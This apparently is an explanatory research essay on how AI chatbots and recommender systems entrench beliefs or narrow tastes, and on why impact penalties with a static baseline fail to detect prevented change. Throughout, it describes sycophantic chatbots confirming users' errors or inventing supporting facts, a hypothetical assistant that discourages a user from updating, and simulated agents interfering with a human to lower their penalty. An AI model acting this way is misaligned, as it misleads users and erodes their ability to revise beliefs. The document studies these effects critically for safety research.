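# Entrenchment and narrowing: AI influence that keeps beliefs and tastes from changing, and how to detect it

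## Impact penalties and influence that prevents change

Entrenchment and narrowing are forms of influence that keep a person's beliefs or tastes from changing. A chatbot entrenches a person's belief by maintaining or strengthening it when they would otherwise have revised it. A recommender system, the software that picks what appears in a feed or playlist, narrows a person when it reduces the range of content they come across or like, or stops that range from growing. Both effects are easy to miss because the person seems much the same afterwards. They are a particular problem for a family of safety techniques, first developed for robots, that assess an AI system by how much it changes its surroundings.

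### Penalizing side effects

DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption to a system's environment that the system's objective does not require. A robot that knocks over a vase while carrying boxes causes a side effect, since it could have gone around the vase, but a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette does not, since an omelette can't be made any other way.

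Designers want a general penalty for side effects because they cannot list them all in advance. If they foresee that a box-moving robot might break a vase, they can deduct points for breaking it, but the robot still has no reason to spare anything else in the room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) therefore suggested penalizing "change to the environment" in general, or giving the system a limited budget of impact. It argued that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people want. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described the approach as a minimalistic kind of value alignment, because "low impact" may be easier to specify than everything humans care about. She also conceded that a useful measure probably cannot be neutral about values. Nobody minds if a robot tips a bucket of water into a swimming pool,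 unless the water was special, so somebody has to decide which changes count.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 frontier models on 201 office software tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, so checking only whether the task was completed would have missed most of these side effects.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. One is a baseline, the state with which the actual state is to be compared. The other is a measure of deviation, which says how far apart the two states are. At each step the system receives

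$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ the state after the system's action, $s'_{t+1}$ the baseline state for the same moment, $d$ the deviation between them, and $\beta$ a weight that sets how much the deviation costs.

Suppose the box-carrying robot gains half a point by taking a shortcut that breaks the vase. The baseline is the room as it stood that morning, the deviation is the number of broken objects, and $\beta$ is 2. The shortcut gains 0.5 points but incurs a 2-point penalty, so the robot walks around the vase. Under the same penalty, a cooking robot that earns 10 points for an omelette loses 6 for breaking three eggs. It still comes out 4 points ahead, so it makes the omelette. The penalty is the same for a broken egg as for a broken vase. It works here because the reward for the omelette is large and the reward for the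 shortcut is small.

Both the deviation measure and the baseline can be badly chosen. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the measure records only whether the system can still get back to the baseline, the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred. They prefer to measure how much harder each possible state has become to reach, then take the average. The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the system starts work, is fine where the system is the only source of change. But where people also eat, move furniture and throw things away, the penalty counts their changes too, which gives the system a reason to prevent them (interference). Later proposals therefore use as their baseline what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

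### From rooms to people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to users of recommender systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Designers usually score such a system by engagement, which is roughly how well its content suits the user's preferences at the time. A system could replace those preferences with others that are easier to satisfy and still score highly. The reward does not include the shift, just as the box-carrying robot's reward does not include the vase. The user's preferences correspond to the room, and a shift in them counts as a side effect.

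*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems that work with people will affect their preferences even if nobody intends it, and that targeted influence is already fairly straightforward. Getting a system to avoid unwanted influence is much harder.

The simplest penalty for influence on people compares their current beliefs or tastes with those they held when the system was switched on, and penalizes the system for any difference. Carroll and colleagues include this static baseline among their proposals but call it "very crude", and they warn that optimizing for it blindly would produce a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

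The argument from the status quo is also weaker for people than for rooms. An owner has arranged her living room more or less as she wants it, and it stays that way until something disturbs it, whereas her opinions are still developing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that preferences change without any help from AI. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, and older people to close relationships and emotional stability. Hunger and scarcity change what people want within hours. Choosing also changes preferences, since people often come to value what they picked more and what they rejected less. A user whose tastes have not changed in five years may be an unusual case that needs explaining.

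Natural change is how a person's beliefs or tastes would have developed without the system's influence. It may be large, small or zero, and it isn't necessarily an improvement. Nobody can observe it directly in someone who used the system, so methods that rely on it have to estimate it.

### Belief, confidence and taste

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that a lump is harmless. Confidence is how sure they are of it. A taste is something they like or want more of, such as disco. Kanwal and Tran model a user's beliefs and preferences as two separate states that change over time and can affect each other. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The tastes a music service records are mostly short-term wants.

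Someone trying to detect influence can sometimes say that a belief ought to have changed, because beliefs can be checked against evidence. A taste, such as a fondness for disco, is not mistaken, so the most an observer can say is that the person would have come to like other things as well without the influence.

Confidence needs separate treatment because it can change while the belief stays the same. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, illustrate this with an old psychological puzzle. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to find the rule behind them, which is that all three numbers are even. She guesses "goes up by two". A chatbot that bases its next example on her guess offers 8-10-12. This fits both her guess and the true rule, so it doesn't help her distinguish them. But if she treats it as a fair sample of sequences that follow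 the true rule, she will become more confident in her guess.

Their mathematics describes a user who reasons perfectly. She starts with some first evidence $d_0$, which gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h|d_0)$, and she tells the chatbot the hypothesis $h^*$ that she currently favours. An unbiased source would draw the next piece of evidence $d_1$ from the real process, and with enough of it she would approach the truth. The agreeable chatbot draws it from $p(d|h^*)$, that is, from a world in which she is already right. Averaged over many users and the examples they receive, the result is

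$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h|d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h|d_0)$$

The spread of opinion across the group is the same as before anyone used the chatbot, but each person becomes more and more certain of whatever she guessed. A researcher who tracked only the group's average belief would find no change. The result does not depend on wishful thinking by the users, whose only mistake is assuming that the evidence is unbiased.

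### A diagnosis, a playlist and a quarrel

The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Joe Riley, a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist in Seattle, put off treatment for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that is often slow-moving. He was convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare change to a more aggressive cancer, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. His oncologist saw no sign of the transformation in the laboratory results or the scans. Riley had been asking several AI tools about his illness, and he sent the oncologist a report from one of them, the search engine Perplexity. His son Ben wrote to two experts whose research the report cited. Both replied within hours that Riley should listen to his oncologist, and one found the summary of his own work unrecognizable. Riley did not begin treatment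 until his health was failing, when he was too weak to tolerate much of it. He died in December 2025.

A belief that survives three doctors' contrary opinions, with an AI report as its main support, looks like entrenchment, but Ben Riley's *The role of AI in the death of my father* offers two possible accounts of the AI's influence. Riley writes that his father believed in the complication because Perplexity told him so. If that is right, the AI first changed his belief and then kept it in place, and a static baseline from before his first question would have registered the initial change. Riley also thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without AI his father would have seized on some other piece of research, because he feared hospitals. In that case, natural change would have led him to about the same belief, and the AI would have made little difference. A single case is not enough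 to determine which account is correct.

This kind of confirmation is easy to get from a chatbot. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a simulated patient who repeated a wrong self-diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted it as their own leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The patient was itself a language model, so the figure measures how often chatbots give in, not how their agreement affects real patients.

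Narrowing is harder to picture because it leaves existing tastes alone and prevents new ones from forming. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight imagines that a recommendation algorithm had controlled all music discovery in 1978. The algorithm plays early hip-hop for listeners who are used to disco and funk. They need to hear it several times before they enjoy it, so engagement is low at first and the algorithm goes back to what they already like. Its prediction that they would not care for hip-hop was accurate, and it stays accurate because the playlists that follow don't give them enough exposure to start enjoying it. In Knight's formal model, enjoyment rises with familiarity and falls again with overexposure, and a service that runs its tests for weeks will miss tastes that take years to form.

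That is a model and a thought experiment, but there is field evidence for something close to it. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a randomized experiment on Spotify in which personalized podcast recommendations reduced the variety of what each user streamed by 11.51% on average. This result is about what people played, so it doesn't establish whether the range of what they liked also shrank.

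Sycophancy is an AI system's agreement with or flattery of its user beyond what the facts warrant, such as telling someone they were right in a falling-out with a friend when the facts don't support it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real past conflict, over eight rounds, with an assistant that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than people with the other assistant. These gaps between the groups after the conversation could arise because flattery made people surer, because the other assistant made people doubt themselves, or from some of each. If they came mostly from doubt in the other group, comparing the flattered users'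 views before and after the conversation might show almost no change.

An assistant can also be sycophantic while contradicting its user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, it may answer that they did what was right for them. Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for affirming a person's actions and self-image, whether or not the model agrees with their explicit claims. In the final article, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

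Sycophancy is a system's behavior and entrenchment is an effect on a person, so either can occur without the other. A user may ignore flattery, and a feed can entrench an opinion without agreeing with anybody, by leaving out whatever would have challenged it. An agreeable chatbot may have a similar effect if people turn to it instead of friends, who sometimes disagree with them and so help them see a quarrel differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that after repeated conversations about personal dilemmas, participants were nearly as likely to take such a problem to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family.

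### The question

A patient who keeps his diagnosis, a listener who keeps her playlist and a friend who keeps his grievance all end up roughly where they started, so a penalty for deviating from a static baseline is close to zero. In principle, comparing people with how they would have changed naturally should detect influence that prevents change. If the patient would have dropped his belief by the spring, then still holding it in the summer is a deviation from that natural course. But this comparison requires an estimate of what he would have believed, and his own son was unsure of that.

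## Why a static baseline misses prevented change

Even if a designer knew exactly how someone's belief would have developed without AI, a penalty with a static baseline would not use that knowledge. An example with invented numbers shows the problem this causes.

### Two assistants

Tom believes that a new bypass has made the roads around his town more dangerous, but accidents have fallen. When he starts using an AI assistant, he gives his belief a probability of 0.70. Over the next ten weeks, his sister, an ambulance driver, will tell him that she gets fewer calls, and the local paper will print the accident figures. Without the assistant, this evidence would lower that probability to 0.43. His odds would go from 7:3 in favor of his belief to about 3:4, which requires evidence about three times as likely if he is wrong as if he is right.

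Assistant A agrees with Tom whenever he brings up the bypass. It suggests that the figures are incomplete and that his sister understands only part of the issue, and after ten weeks he is still at 0.70. Assistant B helps him with letters and recipes and doesn't discuss the bypass, so he falls to 0.43.

| | Tom's belief after ten weeks | Penalty from the static baseline (0.70) | Penalty from the natural baseline (0.43) |
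|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Assistant B | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0 |

The two baselines rank the assistants in opposite order. The static baseline gives the whole penalty to the assistant that had no effect on Tom's belief.

The static baseline can also reward entrenchment. Suppose Tom's ratings earn B 1 point and A 0.9, because he finds A's excuses long-winded. Without a penalty, training would favor B. A static penalty with a weight $\beta$ of 2 lowers B's score to 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 while A keeps its 0.9, so training favors A. In general, training favors preventing the change whenever doing so lowers task reward by less than $0.27\beta$. With the natural baseline, B would keep its 1 point and A would fall to 0.36.

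This arithmetic does not show how often real assistants behave like A. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) concludes that its evidence should "assuage" worries about AI as a source of confirmation.

### Interference

Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant to show how a static baseline leads to interference. The restaurant is a small grid in which a conveyor belt carries a dish one square after each of the agent's moves. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a human eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt, so the task itself gives it no reason to touch the dish.

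The researchers trained agents by trial and error for 10,000 rounds and scored them from 0, for taking the sushi off the belt, to 1, for leaving it there. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8, so they mostly let the human eat. Penalties based on the starting state lowered the score to 0 under two of the three deviation measures: the average loss of reachable states, and attainable utility, which tracks how well the agent could still do on a range of other goals. For each penalty, they tried eight values of the weight $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever worked best, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the result.

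Once the human eats the sushi, states that contain sushi can no longer be reached. This is a loss compared with the starting state, and the agent receives the same penalty whoever caused it. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the human eats it, because this preserves the sushi.

The third measure recorded only whether the agent could return to the exact opening state. It never could, whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and had no effect on behavior. These agents left the sushi alone, but not because of the penalty. Anyone who tests a proposed measure this way should therefore check that the penalty varies.

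With either of the inaction baselines, every measure came close to a perfect score. The human would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing, so the meal no longer counts as a deviation. To compute those baselines, the researchers gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, but nobody has such a model of a person.

In *Measuring side effects*, Krakovna writes that a good measure should not create this incentive. It should penalize a system for its own effects but not for events in the environment, including what other agents do. In Tom's case, those events are his sister's stories and the newspaper.

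A later paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), turns this property into a test. Set the reward for the task to zero, so that only the penalty (or bonus) for side effects remains, and see whether any behavior scores better than the default course of action, such as doing nothing. If one does, the penalty contains an incentive to interfere:

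$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

Here $W$ is the expected total side-effect score of a behavior from the starting state $s_0$, $\pi'$ is the default behavior and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is an alternative. A designer can apply this test to Tom on paper. Under the static baseline, staying off the subject scores $-0.27\beta$ and agreeing with him scores 0, so the penalty fails the test. Under the natural baseline, staying off the subject scores 0, and no behavior can score higher because a distance is never negative.

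The same paper repeated the sushi experiment with agents that received a bonus for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Without a comparison to doing nothing, they interfered with the sushi once per round, and with the comparison they never did. When a neural network had to estimate the bonus, the rates were 0.64 without the comparison and 0.05 with it, so some interference came back along with the estimation errors. The paper's proof that the comparison removes the incentive to interfere covers only deterministic worlds, in which the same action always has the same result, and people are less predictable than that.

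Suppose that in the sixth week Tom tells his assistant that his sister's stories have made him wonder whether he was wrong. He is like the dish near the end of the belt. Under a static penalty, the assistant scores best if he stops wondering, so it might cast doubt on his sister's account or remind him of a bad crash on the bypass the year before. The assistant doesn't have to plan this. If replies that kept users' measured beliefs in place earned more reward during training, they will have become more common. The incentive is strongest when the evidence is best, because better evidence would move Tom further, and the assistant would avoid a larger penalty by stopping him. Carroll and colleagues warn about the same incentive in recommender systems that keep preferences static.

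The sushi agents operated in a grid of a few squares and could stop the human from eating with a single step. Their behavior shows what a static penalty rewards, but not how easily a chatbot would learn to keep a person's beliefs from changing. That depends on how well the chatbot can influence people and on whether its training measures their beliefs at all.

### When the miss occurs

Call Tom's starting belief $x_0$, his natural change $N$, and the difference that the assistant makes $I$. He ends up at $x_0 + N + I$, so the two penalties are

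$$\text{static} = |N + I| \qquad \text{natural} = |I|$$

With Assistant A, $N$ is −0.27 and $I$ is +0.27, so they sum to zero. The static penalty misses an influence completely only when the system cancels a natural change and the quantity that the penalty measures stays where it was.

If Tom would have stayed at 0.70 anyway, the first condition fails. The agreeable assistant then makes no difference to his belief, and both penalties are correctly zero. A designer who is confident that a belief would not have changed over the period can safely use the simpler baseline.

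The second condition can hold in part. If Assistant A slows Tom's change of mind, so that he reaches 0.60 instead of 0.43, the static penalty is 0.10 and the natural penalty is 0.17. The static penalty measures only the part of the natural change that still happened, so it would be even smaller if the assistant held him back more.

As for the third condition, Tom's probability may stay at 0.70 while something else about him changes, such as how willing he is to listen to his sister. A static penalty that also measured this could detect the influence.

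Some agreement does show up against a static baseline. If the assistant's flattery pushes Tom from 0.70 to 0.85, the static penalty is 0.15. This is realistic, since Batista and Griffiths found that information tailored to people's guesses made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The penalty is still too small, because Tom is 0.42 above where he would have been. It also pushes the assistant toward flattering Tom just enough to keep him at 0.70, where the penalty is zero. A company that introduced a static penalty to curb flattery might see its users stop becoming more extreme and conclude that the problem was solved, even though flattery was still keeping users from changing their minds.

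### Whether prevented change is influence

Someone might object that Assistant A hasn't influenced Tom, because he held this opinion before he opened the app and still holds it.

The objection rests on a confusion between doing nothing and preventing change. Someone who holds a door shut while another person pushes on it is doing something, although the door doesn't move. Similarly, Assistant A's influence over ten weeks kept Tom's belief from changing, while Assistant B left the belief alone.

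In research on political media, *Shifting Foundations of Political Communication*, a reply to the critics Holbert, Garrett and Gleason, agrees with them that theories of persuasion generally cover the reinforcement of attitudes as well as their formation and change. In moral philosophy, Philippa Foot held that people have a right to non-interference. As *A Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* describes her analysis, one can violate this right by starting a harmful sequence of events or by sustaining an existing one. Assistant A sustained Tom's mistake as it was coming to an end.

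According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists think that doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and nearly all their opponents think that it is worse. This dispute is mainly about Assistant B, which could have corrected Tom but kept quiet, because Assistant A's replies are actions whichever side is right.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm in a way that makes the comparison precise. Its example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, because half of the patients whom the first treatment fails to help recover on their own. But the first treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while the second does this to 10% of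 patients. A table of deaths and recoveries can't show this difference, because it depends on what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

Their formula for the harm done by an action $a$ in circumstances $x$, when the outcome was $y$, is

$$h(a,x,y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action chosen for comparison, $y^*$ an outcome that it might have led to, and $U$ how good a result is for the person. For each outcome that the default might have produced, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would not have been. It then averages these amounts according to how probable the outcomes are, given what actually happened.

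In Tom's case, the loss is the probability he gives to his false belief, and the default is an assistant that stays off the subject. Assistant A then causes him 0.27 of harm, and Assistant B causes none. We can still calculate the expected harm if we are unsure what would have happened under the default. If there was only a 60% chance that Tom would have dropped to 0.43, and he would otherwise have stayed at 0.70, the expected harm is 0.6 × 0.27, or about 0.16.

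If Tom is right about the bypass, and the ten weeks would have brought him false rumors instead of good evidence, then Assistant A would benefit him under this formula by keeping him at 0.70, even though it would still have influenced him by 0.27. So comparison with the natural baseline shows that a system has held a belief in place, but someone still has to judge whether this was bad for the person.

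Richens and colleagues also give an example of interference from finance. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that averages $100 but varies a lot. Her AI assistant could make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that is averse to variation in her returns never makes this trade, however strong the aversion, and if the aversion is strong enough, the assistant scales back or cancels her investment. It treats market swings as if it had caused them, much as a static penalty treats Tom's change of mind as the AI's doing.

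Some philosophers defend comparing a person's condition with their earlier state. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) argues that a person is in a harmed state if they are either worse off than before or simply badly off. She considers a patient who is about to recover when a doctor gives him a drug that delays his recovery. He is no worse off than he was before he took the drug, so comparing him with his earlier state seems to miss the harm. She replies that he is worse off than before he fell ill, and that the doctor has prolonged this state.

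We could apply the same reply to Tom by setting the baseline before he formed his opinion of the bypass. If he had started at 0.10, Assistant A's penalty would be 0.60 and Assistant B's 0.33. That ranks the assistants correctly, but it penalizes B for a mistake Tom made before B was involved. It also works only for people returning to an earlier view, as a patient returns to health, and not for someone about to accept an idea for the first time. Unruh also separates the question of whether a person is in a harmed state from the question of whether somebody harmed them. She defends using the earlier state to answer the first question, but a penalty on an AI system depends on the second.

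In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman rejects judging actions by comparing how someone fares before and after. His example is a treatment that slows a patient's decline. The treatment helped her, even though she is worse after it than before. The disease caused her decline. He concludes that a baseline should hold outside factors constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones.

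The result also depends on which alternative the comparison uses. Suppose that if Assistant A hadn't agreed with Tom, it would have invented a string of crashes and pushed him to 0.90. Compared with that, agreeing seems to have helped him. Immerman avoids this problem by asking how the person would have fared if the other party had done nothing to them, which makes 0.43 the point of comparison again.

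But doing nothing isn't always the right default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but overlooks one patient's operable tumor. The patient dies without surgery. Like Assistant A, the system left things as they were. The family compares the system with a human reader, who would probably have found the tumor, while the hospital says using the system was the best policy and only outcomes possible under that policy count. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and they think a definition of harm should leave room for it.

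The same disagreement could arise over Tom. Suppose people are entitled to expect an assistant to tell them what the accident figures show, and that this would have brought Tom down to 0.20. Then Assistant B has also failed him, by 0.23, and Assistant A has failed him by 0.50.

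## Choosing what to measure: position, confidence, variety or openness to evidence

Suppose Tom has a third assistant, C, which doesn't discuss the bypass for ten weeks while his belief falls to 0.43. In the eleventh week, it persuades him that the local paper invents its accident figures and that his sister only repeats what she reads there. His belief is still at 0.43, so a penalty on changes to that belief is zero, even with a perfect natural baseline. But the next set of accident figures, which would have lowered his belief further, now hardly changes it.

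A designer with a good baseline still has to decide what to compare with it. The usual choice is position, the average probability that a group of users gives to a claim. The alternatives are confidence, the variety of content people see or like, and openness to evidence, which is how far people's beliefs move when they see new, relevant evidence. Any of these can match its baseline while another does not.

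### Average position

Researchers average positions because they can't observe how one person would have changed on their own, but they can compare a group of users' average with that of a similar group. Batista and Griffiths's result about agreeable chatbots shows what an average can hide. In their proof, they follow a user through one exchange.

1. She has a belief $p(h|d_0)$ about each hypothesis $h$, and she tells the chatbot one of them, $h^*$. The proof assumes that she picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so someone who gives A a probability of 0.6 says "A" six times out of ten.
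2. The chatbot draws an example $d_1$ from $p(d|h^*)$. Across all users, a given example therefore turns up with probability $s(d_1) = \sum_{h^*} p(d_1|h^*)\,p(h^*|d_0)$.
3. She takes the example for unbiased evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Her new belief in $h$ is $p(d_1|h)\,p(h|d_0)$ divided by $q(d_1)$, which is how probable she thought that example was before she saw it. To get $q(d_1)$, she takes the example's probability under each hypothesis, weights it by her belief in that hypothesis, and adds up the results.
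4. To find the average new belief, we multiply each possible new belief by the probability of the example that leads to it, and add up the results:

$$\text{average new belief} = \sum_{d_1} s(d_1)\,\frac{p(d_1|h)\,p(h|d_0)}{q(d_1)}$$

But $s(d_1)$ and $q(d_1)$ are the same sum, so they cancel, leaving $p(h|d_0)\sum_{d_1} p(d_1|h)$. The probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1, so the average stays at $p(h|d_0)$. The chatbot gives examples exactly as often as its users already expected to see them, so as a group they learn nothing.

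The same result appears in a numerical example with two hypotheses, A and B, where B is true. Everyone starts by giving A a probability of 0.60. The evidence is either "a", which has probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true, or "b", for which these probabilities are reversed. A user who sees "a" raises the probability of A to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. A user who sees "b" lowers it to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27.

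Users who see "a" end up with a belief in A of 0.86, and those who see "b" end up with 0.27. An honest chatbot samples from the true distribution, so 20% of its users see "a" and the average belief in A across all its users falls to 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.27, or about 0.39. With the agreeing chatbot, the 60% of users who say "A" see "a" four times out of five, and the 40% who say "B" see it one time in five. This means 56% of its users see "a", and their average belief across both groups is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27, or about 0.60.

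| Users who said | Belief in A at the start | After the honest chatbot | After the agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" (60% of users) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| "B" (40% of users) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Everyone | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The two chatbots have the same effect on people who said "B", because those people were right. All the damage is among people who said "A", and the average doesn't show it because movements in opposite directions cancel out. If the conversations went on long enough, about 60% of the agreeing chatbot's users would be almost certain of A and 40% almost certain of B, and their average would still be 0.60.

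If these people would otherwise have met honest evidence, the natural baseline is 0.39, and comparing averages shows a gap of 0.21. But if they would have met no evidence on the question, the natural baseline is also 0.60, and comparing averages shows no gap, even though most users are becoming certain of something false.

One remedy is to measure how far each person's belief is from what it would have been without the AI, then average those distances. In this example, everybody would have stayed at 0.60, so the average distance after a single exchange is 0.29. Real people start with different beliefs, and a control group doesn't show what any one user would have believed. Researchers can still compare how opinions are distributed in the two groups, for instance by counting how many people in each are more than 90% sure.

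The assumption in step 1 matters. If all the users named the hypothesis they thought more likely, they would all say "A", and the average would rise to 0.74, which would show up even against a static baseline. But if opinions were divided, with half the users starting at 0.60 for A and half at 0.60 for B, both halves would become surer while the average stayed at 0.50.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations to explain why some people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after talking to chatbots. Their simulated user reasons perfectly and starts out giving a probability of 0.5 to some claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion drawn from her current belief, and the chatbot looks up two facts, each with a 3 in 5 chance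 of pointing toward the truth. With probability $\pi$ it replies sycophantically, telling her whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced and making up a fact if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of $\pi$ and counted the users who became at least 99% certain of the false answer. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached one half when every reply was. When every reply was sycophantic, the other half of users became certain of the truth, so the group's average belief would have been about 0.5, as it was at the start.

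Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. When they restricted the chatbot to true facts, fewer users reached false certainty, but the rate still rose with $\pi$, because a chatbot can support a false belief by choosing which truths to mention. Checking its statements for errors would therefore not detect this influence. The second remedy was to give users a correct understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot works and let them estimate how sycophantic theirs was. This also helped, but they were still at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. With both remedies, the rate of false certainty was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was 0.2 or more. A chatbot that stuck to facts misled these informed users more than one that made facts up, probably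 because selective truth is harder to recognize.

Informed users of a very sycophantic chatbot ended up near 0.5, where they began, whereas they would have learned the truth from an impartial one. A before-and-after comparison would not detect this problem, because the users were neither misled nor overconfident.

These results come from a model whose parameters the researchers chose to be plausible, though they report that the pattern does not depend strongly on those choices. The user in the model has no source of information except the chatbot, whereas Tom has a sister and a newspaper. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That seems right for people who take a chatbot's replies as seriously as the ideal reasoner does, but someone who pays little attention to them may be safer.

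### Confidence

Measuring confidence picks up some of what an average misses. Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, who each played three rounds of the 2-4-6 game with GPT-5.1. In every round, players saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the others. All its sequences followed the true rule (three even numbers), but the researchers varied how it chose them. One version had to choose sequences that fit the player's guess, and another had to choose ones that contradicted it, such as 2-8-14 for someone who guessed "goes up by two". A third used a prepared list of random even numbers, and a fourth had no instructions about choosing examples.

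| How the chatbot chose its examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth version, the chatbot flattered players but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

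The difference between random examples and the default chatbot is far too large to be chance, but the evidence for some of the other comparisons is weaker. Examples that fit the guess did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than examples that contradicted it. Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the one that had to give examples fitting the guess, but their test for discovery rates counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is larger than either rate (5.9% and 8.4%). The two chatbots' similar effects on confidence support the claim better.

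The choice of baseline affects how harmless the default chatbot looks. Players who used it became 5 points more confident than at the start. But they were 62 points too confident compared with players who received random examples, because unbiased evidence would have made them doubt their first guess. Some players left before giving a final rating, most often in the random group (16%). Even if those who left that group had not changed their confidence, the group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

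The game took about five minutes and had no consequences for the players. Batista and Griffiths say political or social beliefs might be harder to shift, or the effect on them might be stronger because developers train models so heavily to avoid giving offense. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which is otherwise skeptical of such worries, cites the experiment as evidence that AI may increase confirmation bias.

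People should become more confident when they learn something, so rising confidence isn't always a bad sign. In the example with A and B, users of the agreeing chatbot go from being 60% sure of their favored answer to 80% on average. Users of the honest chatbot go from 60% to 75%, because most of them now favor B and have good reason to. If a penalty compared only confidence, the two chatbots would differ by just 5 percentage points, even though the first misleads people and the second teaches them.

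*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) uses a measure that separates these cases. People rated a set of statements before and after working with a chatbot, and their confidence counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong. Someone who became surer of a mistake got a lower score. The less sycophantic of two chatbots turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. We can similarly score users in the example with A and B by the probability they give to the truth. This rises from 0.40 to 0.61 with the honest chatbot and doesn't change with the agreeing one. The method only works if somebody knows the right answer, so it can't be used for tastes or disputes about values.

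Measuring confidence would not detect Assistant C's influence on Tom either. He is no surer about the bypass than he would have been anyway, but he will treat the next piece of evidence differently.

### Variety of exposure and taste

A music or news feed may narrow what people see or like without changing what they believe. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates two processes that people often treat as one. It uses "filter bubble" only for the system's selection of limited content, and "echo chamber" for a change in the user, whose interest in something grows or shrinks with repeated exposure to it.

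To study the echo chamber alone, they imagined a system that shows the same item over and over, so that its choices play no part. If liking something tends to make the user like it more, and disliking it tends to make her like it less, her interest will eventually go to an extreme. They then simulated recommenders that chose 5 items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. For about half the items, a click raised the simulated user's interest a little and a missed click lowered it. For the rest, the effects were reversed. With four of the five recommenders, the items shown and the user's strongest interests both quickly narrowed to about five. The fifth chose at random and kept showing everything, but interests still drifted toward extremes, much more slowly.

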